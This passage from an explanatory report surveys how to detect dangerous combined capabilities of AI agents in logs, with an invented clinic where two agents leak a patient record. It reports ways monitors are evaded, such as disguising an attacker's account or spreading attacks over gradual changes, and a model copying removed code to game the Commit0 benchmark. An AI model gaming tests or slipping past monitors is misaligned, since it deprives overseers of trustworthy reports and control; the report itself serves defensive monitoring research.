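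A safer choice is to let groups overlap. The program could start from each public page and follow the arrows backwards for a limited number of steps, so one run could belong to several pages' groups. Li and colleagues similarly locate a suspicious entry, trace it backwards and forwards, and then judge the whole path. Their procedure reconstructed the attacks in four test scenarios. Such tests show that the graph can represent an attack across agents, but they give little idea of how many harmless runs the program would link in ordinary use. Somebody also has to decide which events to start from.

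### Runs with no recorded link

Sometimes the logs contain no message, file or account that connects two runs. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) groups conversations from different accounts by how similar their content is. A local monitor first gives each conversation a suspicion score. The system then adds the conversation to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. When several moderately suspicious conversations collect in a cluster, a language model reads them together.

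They tested this on simulated traffic, counting an attack as caught if the system refused any of its requests. These are the results, with the harmless conversations per harmful one in the left-hand column:

| Harmless per harmful | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Local | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Local | 55% | 1.47% |
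| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Grouping helped, though both monitors did worse when there was more harmless traffic. The local monitor had some success detecting these attacks, so they did leave some evidence in individual conversations. Cluster review depends on that evidence, because the system sends a cluster for review only after some of its conversations score high enough.

When Brown and colleagues had people attack the system for two months, parts of one attack ended up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed review. Ambiguous conversations also stayed in clusters too long and caused false alarms. The final version compares each request with several related clusters instead of one, and removes duplicates before selecting the most suspicious conversations for review.

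Similarity between traces is better for finding repeated attempts at one task than for finding combinations of different abilities. The clinic's records agent and web agent do different work, so their traces might never share a cluster, even on the day they publish a patient's record. Recorded links are more reliable when they exist, and the clinic can measure their reliability. It could have the records agent save 200 harmless test files for the web agent to open, then count how many transfers the linking program finds. If it finds 190, the program misses about 5% of links of that kind. The clinic could also review a random sample of the links the program draws in ordinary traffic to estimate what share are false.

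## Recognising combinations already known to be dangerous

Once a program has linked the traces of the clinic's records agent and web agent into one group, a detector has to decide whether to raise an alert. If people already know that the two agents can together publish a patient's record, the detector can look for that combination. It might compare the group's abilities with a list (a set test), check events against an ordered rule, or have a language model read the linked traces.

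### Set tests

A set test translates each log entry into an ability and checks whether the group has shown every ability in some minimal unsafe set. In the first extract from the clinic's log, `read_record` counts as *r* (read patient records), `save_file` as *s* (save in the shared folder), `get_file` as *g* (get files from the folder) and `post_page` as *w* (write to the public site). The linking program joins R1 and W1 at entry 7, when the web agent opens the letter. By then W1 has already posted the opening hours, so the group has shown all four abilities, and the test raises an alert six seconds before the patient's record goes public.

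The test would have raised the same alert if the letter had been a notice about holiday closures. An alert means that a group has used every part of a combination, but not necessarily together. In the holiday case, the alert would still be useful to someone checking whether the clinic's agents have the capability, but it would be a false alarm to someone looking for leaks.

Ordinary log-search software can run such a test. Elastic's *EQL syntax reference*, the manual for one search language, describes a "sample" query, which finds several kinds of event in any order as long as they share a value, such as a group's identifier. Sample queries can't include a time limit.

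Translating tools into abilities is a common source of errors. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) sorted tools into classes such as payments and deletions by searching their names for certain words. Their program chose exactly the right classes for 47 of the 54 tools that they labelled by hand. An earlier version classed some tools for the messaging service Slack as approvals because it searched for the letters "ack".

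A new tool with the same effect as an old one causes similar trouble. If the clinic replaced `post_page` with a tool called `sync_site`, a test that relied on tool names would miss *w* until somebody updated the test. A test that uses the log's record of which objects each tool wrote is safer, because the news page changes no matter which tool the agent uses.

### Five hundred false alarms

Suppose a dangerous combination has three steps: reading a private record, saving a shared file and posting to a public page. Each step is harmless by itself, and they occur independently in 5%, 5% and 2% of linked groups. All three then coincide in

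0.05 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00005

of groups, or 50 per million. A company with ten million linked groups would get 500 alerts even if none of its agents had ever leaked anything.

The company might want a warning when only one step is missing, in time to prevent the harm. Exactly two of the three steps occur in 0.435% of groups, which adds 43,500 alerts to the 500. Early warnings are therefore practical only for the worst outcomes, or where the missing step is unusual. Taking the type of task into account might also limit the number of alerts. *SafetyDrift* (2026) found that agents were more likely to drift into violations on communication and data-handling tasks than on technical ones. Its monitor, which uses the type of task, detected 94.7% of violations with 3.7 steps of warning.

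The figure of 500 is also optimistic, because steps are rarely independent. If half of the groups that read a record also save a file, the total rises to 5,000. Chance matches are also more common in large groups. If the percentages apply to single runs, about 54% of groups of 50 runs will include all three steps.

Requiring the same data to pass through all three steps removes most of these alerts. Suppose the saved file contains text from the private record in one in ten of the 500 groups, and the public page contains text from that file in one in ten of those. Five alerts then remain. They may still be harmless, for example if a patient agreed to let the clinic publish a thank-you letter, but a person can check five cases in a morning. The size of the reduction depends on these two shares, which the company would have to measure in its own logs.

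### Ordered rules

An ordered rule can include this requirement. For the clinic, it might be: a run reads a patient's record and saves text from it in a file, then another run opens that version of the file and posts text from it. A small program called a state machine records how far each case has got. Each unfinished case is a partial match, which *hSPICE* (2020), a paper on processing streams of events, defines as a copy of the state machine that has not reached its final state. Here the partial match also has to store which data it is following. The rule handles the eight entries like this:

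| Entry | Event | Patient 4471 | Patient 2096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 reads record 4471 | Read by R1 | |
| 2 | R1 saves the letter | In `letter.txt`, version 1 | |
| 3 | R2 reads record 2096 | In `letter.txt`, version 1 | Read by R2 |
| 4–6 | W1 posts the opening hours | In `letter.txt`, version 1 | Read by R2 |
| 7 | W1 opens the letter | Opened by W1 | Read by R2 |
| 8 | W1 posts the letter's text | Alert | Read by R2 |

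Posting the opening hours does not trigger the rule, because `hours.txt` contains no text from a record. But because the rule searches for copied text, it would have missed the patient's details if R1 had paraphrased them. The clinic could track files instead of copied text, which would catch the paraphrase but also flag every harmless file that R1 saved after reading a record.

Elastic's language has a "sequence" query for rules of this kind, but all events in a sequence must share a linking value. In the clinic, R1 links entries 1 and 2, the letter links entries 2 and 7, and W1 links entries 7 and 8. The linking program would have to add a common label to all four entries before the query could match them.

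### Partial matches that stay open for days

Patient 2096's partial match stays open after entry 8, because R2 might still save something. If a supplier's agents read two million records a day, and each read opens a 200-byte partial match that the program keeps for 30 days, the program holds 60 million partial matches at a time. These take up 12 gigabytes, which one server can hold in memory.

The number of partial matches can grow much faster if the rule doesn't follow particular data. If a group reads 1,000 records and then saves 1,000 files, every read can pair with every save, which makes a million partial matches. If it then opens 1,000 files, there are a billion. *Foundations of Complex Event Processing* (2017) found that the memory two existing systems used was closely related to the number of partial matches. *CORE* (Bucchi, Grez and colleagues, 2021) presents a program that represents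 all the partial matches in a compact structure instead of storing each one separately. The program updates this structure in constant time per event and lists individual matches only when a sequence is complete.

Elastic uses a cruder method. For each linking value, a sequence query keeps only the newest partial match at each stage. This is usually enough to raise an alarm, since the event that would have completed an older match also completes the newer one. But if the label identified only the group, and R1 had read two records before saving the letter, the alert might point to the wrong patient. A separate label for each patient would prevent this.

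Partial matches also need a way to expire. An Elastic rule can set a maximum time for the whole sequence or specify an event that cancels the match. A time limit misses slow sequences, just as a time window does in linking. Cancelling the match when somebody deletes the file is better, provided no run has opened the file by then. The clinic could also store the label "contains text from record 4471" with the file, so that the label lasts as long as the file.

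### How well ordered rules work on recorded attacks

Kekatos and colleagues applied five general rules to existing records of single agents. The rules require an agent to have approval before it takes certain kinds of risky action, such as deleting something, making a payment or sending data out. They flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks from the STAC collection, in which each step tends to look harmless, and 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo records of GPT-4o. They also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

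These figures provide little evidence about the value of checking the order of actions, because the records hardly ever contained an approval. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs had one. The rules therefore flagged nearly every risky type of action, as a simple list of tool names would have done. The records also had no timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues could test rules with time limits only on logs they had written themselves.

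A rule that followed data was more selective. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the general rule for payments flagged 44% of harmless runs. A second rule flagged a payment only if the receiving account had never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. It flagged 24% of harmless runs, but it detected 70.0% of successful attacks, down from 79.2%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but in a larger set of 700, from many models, the second rule removed 75 false alarms. The reduction in false alarms is much smaller than in the three-step example because people often have good reasons to pay a new account.

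An attacker can also exploit such a rule. Kekatos and colleagues reversed 94% of the rule's 403 alerts on banking runs by adding one line that made the attacker's account look like an existing contact. They then changed the rule to trust an account only if a lookup by the agent had returned it. This change stopped the attack without affecting detection or false alarms, but it would not stop an attacker who controlled the lookup tool.

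Both set tests and rules of this kind miss combinations that nobody has listed. If the web agent sent the letter out in the clinic's newsletter, a rule that ended with `post_page` would not fire. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, instead have a language model write a rule for each task that describes the permitted sequences of tool calls, and their system blocks everything else. They calculate that even if an attacker fully controlled the agent, these rules would exclude 93–95% of attacks in AgentDojo and 62–85% in Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks. But each rule covers a single task. In the clinic, R1 was saving a letter for a doctor and W1 was posting what it found in the folder, so both agents might stay within their rules.

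### Language models that read the traces

A language model can recognise a paraphrased record or an unfamiliar tool without a new rule. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* compares 17 monitor setups, most of which use language models with different instructions, on about 6,200 synthetic traces. The paper describes each monitor by which part of the trace it receives, when it gives a score, and how it produces that score. A monitor with a cumulative view receives everything up to the current message.

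The traces contain two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent. In a prompt injection, the agent reads a malicious instruction in a tool's output and follows it. These results use Google's Gemma 4 26B as the monitor. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and recall is the highest the monitor achieved with a false positive rate of at most 10%.

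| What the monitor sees and judges | Decomposition: AUROC | Recall | Injection: AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message; the agent's action | 0.904 | 78.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% |
| Everything so far; the purpose of the tasks | 0.960 | 95.6% | 0.521 | None possible |
| Everything so far; the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% |

The top and bottom rows are the fairest comparison, because both monitors judge the agent's action and differ mainly in how much they see. The cumulative view also raised AUROC on decomposition attacks by 0.023 to 0.066 for all nine models that ran both versions. The monitor in the middle row failed on injections because the harmless traces also contained malicious instructions, which the agent had ignored. It gave 63% of those traces the maximum score, so no threshold could keep false alarms below 10%.

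The benchmark also measures whether a monitor's first flag comes at a useful time. It defines a harm window,

*W* = [*E*, *O*ₑₓₑ꜀]

where *E* is the message in which the agent first commits to anything harmful and *O*ₑₓₑ꜀ is the tool call that carries out the overall goal. In one trace, the window opens when the agent commits to sending a phishing email and closes when it mails the stolen passwords to the attacker. On decomposition attacks, even the best Gemma monitor placed its first flag inside the window only 49.5% of the time. Nearly all the other flags were early. Of 21 early flags that the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation, such as drafting the phishing message. This matters if a flag stops the agent, but much less in a search of stored logs.

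On most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions also flagged 28–48% of traces in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

The benchmark defines a multi-agent version but does not test it. In that version, a monitor may read the traces of all the agents a company controls, merged in chronological order. Every trace in the experiments has one central agent, so the results support reading a whole trace instead of one message, but only suggest that reading a whole linked group would help further. The closest test mixed unrelated harmless requests into the attacks, which lowered recall by one to five percentage points, but a linked group could contain far more irrelevant material.

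The permitted false positive rate is a bigger obstacle for rare combinations. Flagging 10% of ten million harmless groups would produce a million alerts, compared with 500 from the three-step set test. When the false positive rate was limited to 2%, five of the six main pairings of Gemma monitor and attack type had no usable threshold.

### Long traces and shared blind spots

A language model may fail to use evidence it has been given. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gave monitors a user's request for a personal detail and an assistant's answer, which sometimes contained another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case. Nine language models averaged 60.9% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. When Xu added a sentence asking whether the value was of the right kind,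 the average for seven of the models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The nine ranged in capability from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so today's stronger models may need less help. The clinic would still do well to ask its monitor whether text from a patient's record reached the public site, and not just whether anything looks harmful.

Long traces make some models much less reliable. In another experiment, Xu gave monitors the information they needed and a rule for using it, then lengthened the trace from 2 to 64 turns. Five of the seven models did about as well as before, but the other two lost up to 39 percentage points. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer inputs can lower accuracy even when the model can still find the relevant passage. On one addition task, a small model's accuracy fell from 96% to 11% with 30,000 extra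 tokens. An average over several models would hide such failures, so a company has to test its own monitor on groups as long as its real ones.

Monitoring also takes more compute as a group's log gets longer. A monitor that rereads everything whenever a message arrives reads the equivalent of 20,100 messages for a group with 200 messages of equal length. A search of stored logs can avoid this by reading each group's log once.

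A monitor may also share the agents' blind spots, particularly if the same model runs both. If the agents treat everything in the shared folder as fit to publish, the monitor may do the same. Different models can also miss the same flaw. Xu had two leading models check an early version of the test, and both approved all 40 scenarios. A simple count then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, a pattern that would have let a monitor beat chance without understanding the question. Combining different monitors can still help. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites work by Koran and colleagues in which three different monitors improved detection 2.4 times as much as three copies of one.

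A language model may do better alongside a program that tracks links between actions. Xu cites a study by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland in which agents spread an attack over several changes to a codebase. Monitors given more of the history were still easy to evade. Adding a monitor that tracked suspicious links between changes cut the evasion rate for gradual attacks from 93% to 47%.

A company could run a set test or an ordered rule on every group and have a language model read only the flagged groups. Reading 500 groups takes little compute, and the model could dismiss cases such as the thank-you letter. But it would not receive any group that the test or rule missed, including any that leaked a record through a newsletter nobody had thought to list.

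## Finding combinations that nobody has listed

Lists of dangerous combinations are never complete. In *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025) checked a guide from the security organisation OWASP against research on groups of agents and found ten kinds of threat that it did not cover at all. These include threats that arise only when somebody coordinates agents that are each safe alone. A detector also needs more detail than such a guide contains, down to particular tools and files. If nobody had thought of a leak through a newsletter, the clinic would have to start from the logs to find it.

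### Actions that coincide more often than chance predicts

The simplest search counts which actions turn up in the same linked groups. Suppose a supplier has a million linked groups, with action A in 10,000 of them and action B in 5,000. If the two actions are unrelated, they should coincide in about

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 50

groups. If they coincide in 400, that is eight times the expected number. Chance would rarely produce a count outside the range 36 to 64, so something connects A and B.

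The connection usually has an innocent explanation. Perhaps A and B both belong to tasks that involve patient letters, and only 100,000 groups do such tasks. A occurs in 10% of those groups and B in 5%, so we would expect 500 coincidences by chance, more than the 400 observed. An analyst therefore has to compare groups that do the same kind of work.

A dangerous combination may also be too rare to change the count much. If A and B normally occur together in 50 groups, ten leaks would raise the total to 60, but a total of 60 or more occurs by chance about 9% of the time.

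It is tempting to concentrate on combinations that should almost never occur, since a single sighting then looks remarkable. Suppose that three tools each appear in about 0.37% of groups. In a million groups, all three should coincide 0.05 times on average. The probability of seeing them together at least once is

1 − e^(−0.05) ≈ 4.9%

This probability is just below the 5% threshold that many scientists use for significance. But fifty tools form 19,600 triples, and if all of them were this rare, about 956 would appear at least once by chance, so a single appearance would not distinguish a real leak from the rest.

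Waiting for repeated sightings removes most of the chance results:

| Groups containing the same triple | Triples expected to reach this by chance |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 956 |
| At least 2 | 24 |
| At least 3 | 0.4 |
| At least 4 | 0.005 |

A triple that appears in three groups is therefore worth investigating, but by then any harm has happened three times. Requiring the same data to pass through all three steps, as an ordered rule does, can identify a case the first time it occurs. If this requirement again removed 99% of chance coincidences, about ten of the 956 sightings would remain.

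### Anomaly scores

An anomaly score measures how much a run or a linked group differs from ordinary ones. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, describe a simple version. They represent each step of a run as a list of *d* numbers, *h*₁ to *h*_d, and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number over runs known to have gone well. The score of a step is

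*z* = √[ (1/*d*) Σ ((*h*ᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ)² ]

which is roughly its distance from a normal step in standard deviations. A run's score is that of its most unusual step. The monitor flags a run that scores higher than 90% of the good runs, which fixes the false positive rate at about 10%. Recall depends on how unusual the bad runs are.

Naagarajan and Streif tested several scores on a single agent that served simulated customers and sometimes failed without an error message. A score based on the model's internal activations reached an AUROC of 0.787, but action logs don't contain activations. A score based on the text of the run reached 0.551, and one based on rare patterns in a graph of the run reached 0.619. Counting the steps reached 0.716, higher than the text and graph scores, because failed runs tended to be longer. If a detector scores no higher than a step count, it probably captures little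 about what went wrong.

A common way to score a sequence is to measure the surprise of each action as −ln *p*, where *p* is the action's probability given the one before it. If only one in 5,000 files that web agents open comes from a patient's record, opening such a file scores 8.5. A routine step with a probability of one half scores 0.7. If the monitor added up the scores, thirteen routine steps would look more suspicious than opening the patient's file, so it has to use the highest score or adjust for the sequence's length.

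A program can score single points, arrows or whole paths in a graph. The clinic's leak has ordinary points, such as a letter and a news page, and ordinary arrows, since the web agent reads the shared folder every day. Only the path from a patient's record to a public page is unusual. *SentinelAgent* (2025) describes a detector that works at all three levels, but tests it on only two systems.

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, ran a larger test on traces from two multi-agent systems, a stock market assistant and a research assistant. The false positive rates here follow from the precision and recall they report:

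| Method | Training data | Stock: recall | Stock: false positives | Research: recall | Research: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Labelled normal and anomalous traces | 97.0% | 0.4% | 98.8% | 12% |
| SVDD | Normal traces only | 96.4% | 3% | 97.7% | 24% |
| k-means | Unlabelled traces | 95.4% | 31% | 81.4% | 14% |

The task was easier than finding a joint capability. Pathak and colleagues labelled a trace anomalous if it contained two calls to the same agent or tool, and the number of tool calls was one of the features their detectors relied on most. Anomalies were also common, making up more than 60% of the traces. Most of the anomalies the detectors missed were short runs that took a wrong path without repeating a step or causing an error. A leak made up of ordinary steps would look much like these runs.

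*MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test, in which teams of agents solved escape-room puzzles and a program checked every step. Across 25 detection methods, the best AUROC was 0.60 without training labels, 0.70 with only normal steps to learn from, and 0.88 with labelled errors. Almost 20% of the steps were wrong, so these anomalies were not rare either. They were also mistakes rather than dangerous achievements, and a joint capability may involve no mistake.

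The better scores come from detectors trained on labelled examples, which nobody has for an unlisted combination. These scores can also be misleading. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained detectors on attacks against single agents. One detector that used only tool names and similar metadata scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in training and testing, but 0.640 when the test tasks were new, because it had partly learned to recognise the tasks. When the detectors could also read the tools' arguments and results, the best one caught 93% of attacks on new tasks, with a false positive rate of 7.1%. Zavrak also notes that the detector in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) flagged 66.7% of harmless traces.

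In Zavrak's data, representing a run as a graph helped little, and the best method didn't use a graph. Links may matter more when an attack crosses several systems. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested this on conventional security logs. With ten false positives allowed a day, linking events raised recall from 62% to 81% on attacks that crossed several layers of a computer system, but only from 63% to 66% on attacks within one layer. At its usual setting, the linked detector raised 19 false positives a day, compared with 11 without links. A joint capability is more like the attacks that cross layers, so the extra false positives are probably worth accepting.

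Tests should also include harmless groups that look suspicious. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) includes such cases in its tests of monitors for secret collusion between agents. Its harmless cases include agents that coordinate honestly in a private channel and agents that refuse an instruction to collude. Its main metric is recall with false alarms limited to 1% of harmless cases. A similar test for the clinic would include groups that publish a patient's letter with permission.

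### Clusters and summaries

Language models can describe traces in a few words, and a program can then group the descriptions. Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) does this for conversations with Claude. A model first summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as its topic. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers. A program then groups the lists into clusters using k-means, which places a chosen number of centres and assigns each list to the nearest one. Finally, a model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title for it. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

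Clio can find coordination that no single conversation reveals, without anyone having to describe the scheme in advance. It produced a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them.

The scheme stood out because it was large, and a small one would probably have disappeared into another cluster. K-means places its centres to keep the total squared distance to the points small, and ten points among a million barely affect that total. Suppose the program sorts a million linked groups into 1,000 equal clusters, and ten leaks land in the same one. A model that reads 50 of its 1,000 members has only a 40% chance of seeing any of the leaks. Even if it does, an accurate title for the cluster will describe the other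 990 members.

Privacy rules remove small clusters too. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on such systems, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of what Clio would discard. Anthropic lifts the size limits for safety investigations, but Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behaviour is absent.

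Later systems have the same difficulty. *Urania* (2025) adds differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the output. This protects users but also tends to hide events that happened only once. *TraceDance* (2026) applies Clio's approach to 20,000 sessions of the agents Claude Code and OpenClaw. It sorts them into 20 clusters by subject and another 20 by type of task, so each cluster averages 1,000 sessions. The clusters give a good overview of what people use the agents for, but one of that size could easily hide ten unusual sessions.

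Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, lets an analyst direct the search in plain language. In one example from Transluce's *Docent Agent*, a model identifies what went wrong in each transcript, groups the failures, and divides the groups until each is specific enough to act on. The instruction is to find "prevalent" (common) failures, so this search too would miss a single leak. An analyst could instead ask a model whether an agent always calls tools in a particular order, or what changed across all the transcripts after a certain date, as *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests.

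A model's answer to such a question may be wrong, so it should come with evidence. *TerraLingua* (2026) has a model annotate the life of each agent in a simulated world, and the model must leave out any event or behaviour that it can't support with an exact quotation from the log. For a claim about the clinic's leak, a reader would want a quotation from each agent's trace, with the same text appearing in each.

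### Comparing one set of agents with another

A behaviour that is rare overall may be common in one set of agents. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, use this to find misbehaviour without describing it first. Their program summarises each action and places the summaries on a map, with similar ones close together. For each point *p* on the map, it calculates

Δ(*p*) = *f*(*p*) − *f̄*(*p*)

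where *f*(*p*) is how densely one set's actions cluster around *p*, and *f̄*(*p*) is the average density for the other sets. A person then reads examples from the places where Δ is high.

Zhong and colleagues compared several models on Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. One cluster belonged mainly to the model MiniMax-M2.5, which had been searching the project's history and copying the original code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. A language model might not have flagged the copying. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar search from another benchmark, it described the search as routine until they told it what to look for.

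In a further test, the misbehaviour made up 1.1% of actions. A reviewer who followed the program's order would reach a first example after about four items, rather than after 91 items in random order. But 1.1% is about a thousand times the rate of ten in a million, and Zhong and colleagues warn that misbehaviour in a single run may not form a visible cluster. The advantage over random order also shrinks if the behaviour is equally common in every set.

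The clinics' supplier could compare clinics that have a shared folder with clinics that don't, or the weeks before an update with the weeks after. It would first have to change the summaries. Zhong and colleagues' program summarizes one action at a time and leaves out file names so that the same action looks alike in different projects. In the clinic, that would remove `letter.txt`, the name that connects the two agents. A summary of the whole path, such as "text from a private record reached a public page through a shared file", would keep the connection.

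### Learning combination rules from logs

If a program could learn combination rules from the logs, it could compute their closure and predict joint capabilities that nobody had yet seen. But a successful sequence shows only that its abilities were enough together, not which of them were necessary. The clinic's leak used four abilities: reading records (*r*), saving to the folder (*s*), getting files from it (*g*) and posting (*w*). The log is consistent with any of the 15 non-empty subsets of these being enough. For example, *w* alone might have been enough if the web agent had some other way to see patient records.

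Failed attempts by groups with fewer abilities provide the missing information. If a group with *r*, *s* and *g* tries to publish a record and can't, none of the seven non-empty subsets of those abilities is enough. Four failures, each by a group missing a different ability, would rule out all 14 smaller subsets and leave only the full set. Ordinary logs rarely contain such failures, because people don't usually ask agents that lack a posting tool to post a page, and a group that never tried to publish provides no evidence.

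*Safety is Non-Compositional* infers joint dependencies from successful runs. A run counts as evidence for a candidate rule if it contained all the rule's preconditions and no known chain of single-precondition rules explains the result. In a run with ten abilities, all 45 pairs and 120 triples pass this test equally well, so the run may show that some joint rule applied, but not which one. If the list of single-precondition rules is incomplete, an ordinary dependency will look like a joint one. A log that records where each argument came from would narrow the candidates by excluding abilities that contributed nothing.

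It is also unclear how many runs a program would need. According to the paper's abstract, on the order of *n*^(2*k*)/ε runs are enough, where *n* is the number of abilities, *k* the number of preconditions per rule and ε the acceptable error rate. For 50 abilities, three preconditions per rule and an error rate of 1%, that is 50⁶/0.01, or about 1.6 trillion runs. But later in the paper, Spera lists the number of runs needed as an open problem, so the bound is best treated as unproved.

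A standard theorem from learning theory gives a much smaller number under ideal conditions. Fifty abilities allow 921,200 possible rules with three preconditions and one result. Each is either true or false, so there are 2^921,200 possible sets of rules. Suppose every run showed, without error, everything its starting abilities could produce. Any set of rules that fitted all the runs would then very probably have an error rate below ε after about

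ln(2^921,200)/ε ≈ 640,000/ε

runs. For an error rate of 1%, that is 64 million, which a large supplier might have.

Real logs don't meet these conditions, because they show only what agents did, not everything they could have done. The error rate is also an average over all cases, so a set of rules that is right 99.9% of the time could still be missing one that matters in one group in 100,000. Guaranteeing that the program finds that rule would require an error rate below one in 100,000, which would take about 64 billion runs. For rare combinations, logs are therefore more useful for suggesting rules to test than for establishing them.

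### Starting from the outcome

An outcome-first search starts from a result that no single agent has achieved in tests and traces it back to the runs that produced it. Somebody still has to list the results that matter, but that list is shorter than a list of all the ways to bring them about. For example, the single entry "a patient's record on a public page" covers a leak through a shared folder, a newsletter or any other route the agents invent.

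The clinic would first test each agent alone, with plenty of time, and record what it achieved. A program would then scan the public pages for text that matched patient records. It would find version 89 of the news page, which neither agent had produced in its tests, and follow the links back to the record of patient 4471. The program would read far less of the logs than a full scan would, because it would examine only the runs that led to a suspicious result.

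The clinic could even do without a list of results if it flagged any text that an agent published or sent without permission to read the source. This rule would flag the news page, since the web agent can't open patient records. But it would also flag every letter that one agent properly drafted for another to send, so the clinic would still have to specify which transfers it allows.

Analysts already start from outcomes. In one Transluce example, Docent picks out the tasks on which a newer model did worse than an older one, then compares a failed run with successful runs of the same task. The cheating on Commit0 was also visible in the run times. MiniMax-M2.5 took 376 seconds with the shortcut and 1,404 without it, so an analyst could have started by asking why it was so fast. Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face knew of an intrusion before they reconstructed the agents'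 actions from logs.

Ma and colleagues' results give some support to working backwards. When one error led to others, their detectors missed the first slightly more often than similar errors that occurred alone, but were generally better at finding errors in the middle of the chain. But 8% to 30% of errors, depending on the model, occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved, and a search that began with failed puzzles would have missed them all. The clinic's search would also miss a paraphrased record.

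Tracing a result back doesn't always lead to a single decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found that only 66 contained an action that made success impossible. In most of the others, the agent had given up. Several agents may also have taken part in a joint result, including some that made no difference to it.

The comparison with earlier tests is reliable only if those tests showed what each member could do alone. If a group finds a chain of software flaws that no member found in testing, one member might still have been able to find it with another prompt or more time.

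## How rarity limits detection

However a company searches its logs, the few groups it wants to find are mixed in with a very large number of harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose the clinics' supplier has ten million linked groups in a month and ten of them publish a patient's record, a base rate of one in a million. We can use these figures to work out what each search method would find.

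### False alarms

A detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would look excellent on most benchmarks. In this deployment it flags nine of the ten dangerous groups and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 is right. For a base rate π, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*,

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Precision is one half when *f* = π*r*/(1 − π). With these numbers, at least half the flags are correct only if the detector flags at most one in about 1.1 million harmless groups.

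| False positive rate | False flags a month | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 1.1 million | 9 | 50% |

Better recall hardly improves precision. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, catching all ten cases would raise the detector's precision only from 0.09% to 0.10%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about computer break-ins. Its example is a small network with a million log records a day, treated as 100,000 events, and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught both intrusions would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be right. Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends mainly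 on how well it suppresses false alarms, not on how well it recognises intrusions. Published false positive rates for anomaly detectors were at least ten times too high at the time, though some detectors that looked for known attacks came close to the required rate.

Low precision also affects the people who read the alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but research on power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would lose all faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

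Benchmarks tend to hide the problem because dangerous cases are common in them. On a test set with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless groups, the detector above would have a precision of 99.9%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* avoids F1, a popular score that combines precision and recall, because F1 changes with the share of harmful traces. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether monitors can predict an agent's unethical actions before they happen, calculates precision for a base rate of 8%. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. A monitor that just meets both thresholds has a false positive rate of 2.8%, so in the supplier's deployment about one in 37,000 of its flags would be right.

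A detector that judged every step separately would need an even lower false-positive rate. With 20 steps in each group, it could wrongly flag only about one in 22 million steps to keep false flags to nine a month.

### Random samples

The supplier could do without a detector and have reviewers read a random sample. Reading 10% of traces has the same weakness as storing 10% of them, since all three parts of a three-agent leak appear together only 0.1% of the time. If all ten leaks were of this kind, reviewers would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of them in full. If they read 10% of linked groups instead, the chance that the sample contains at least one leak is

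1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

To raise the chance to 95%, they would have to read 26% of the groups or 64% of the traces.

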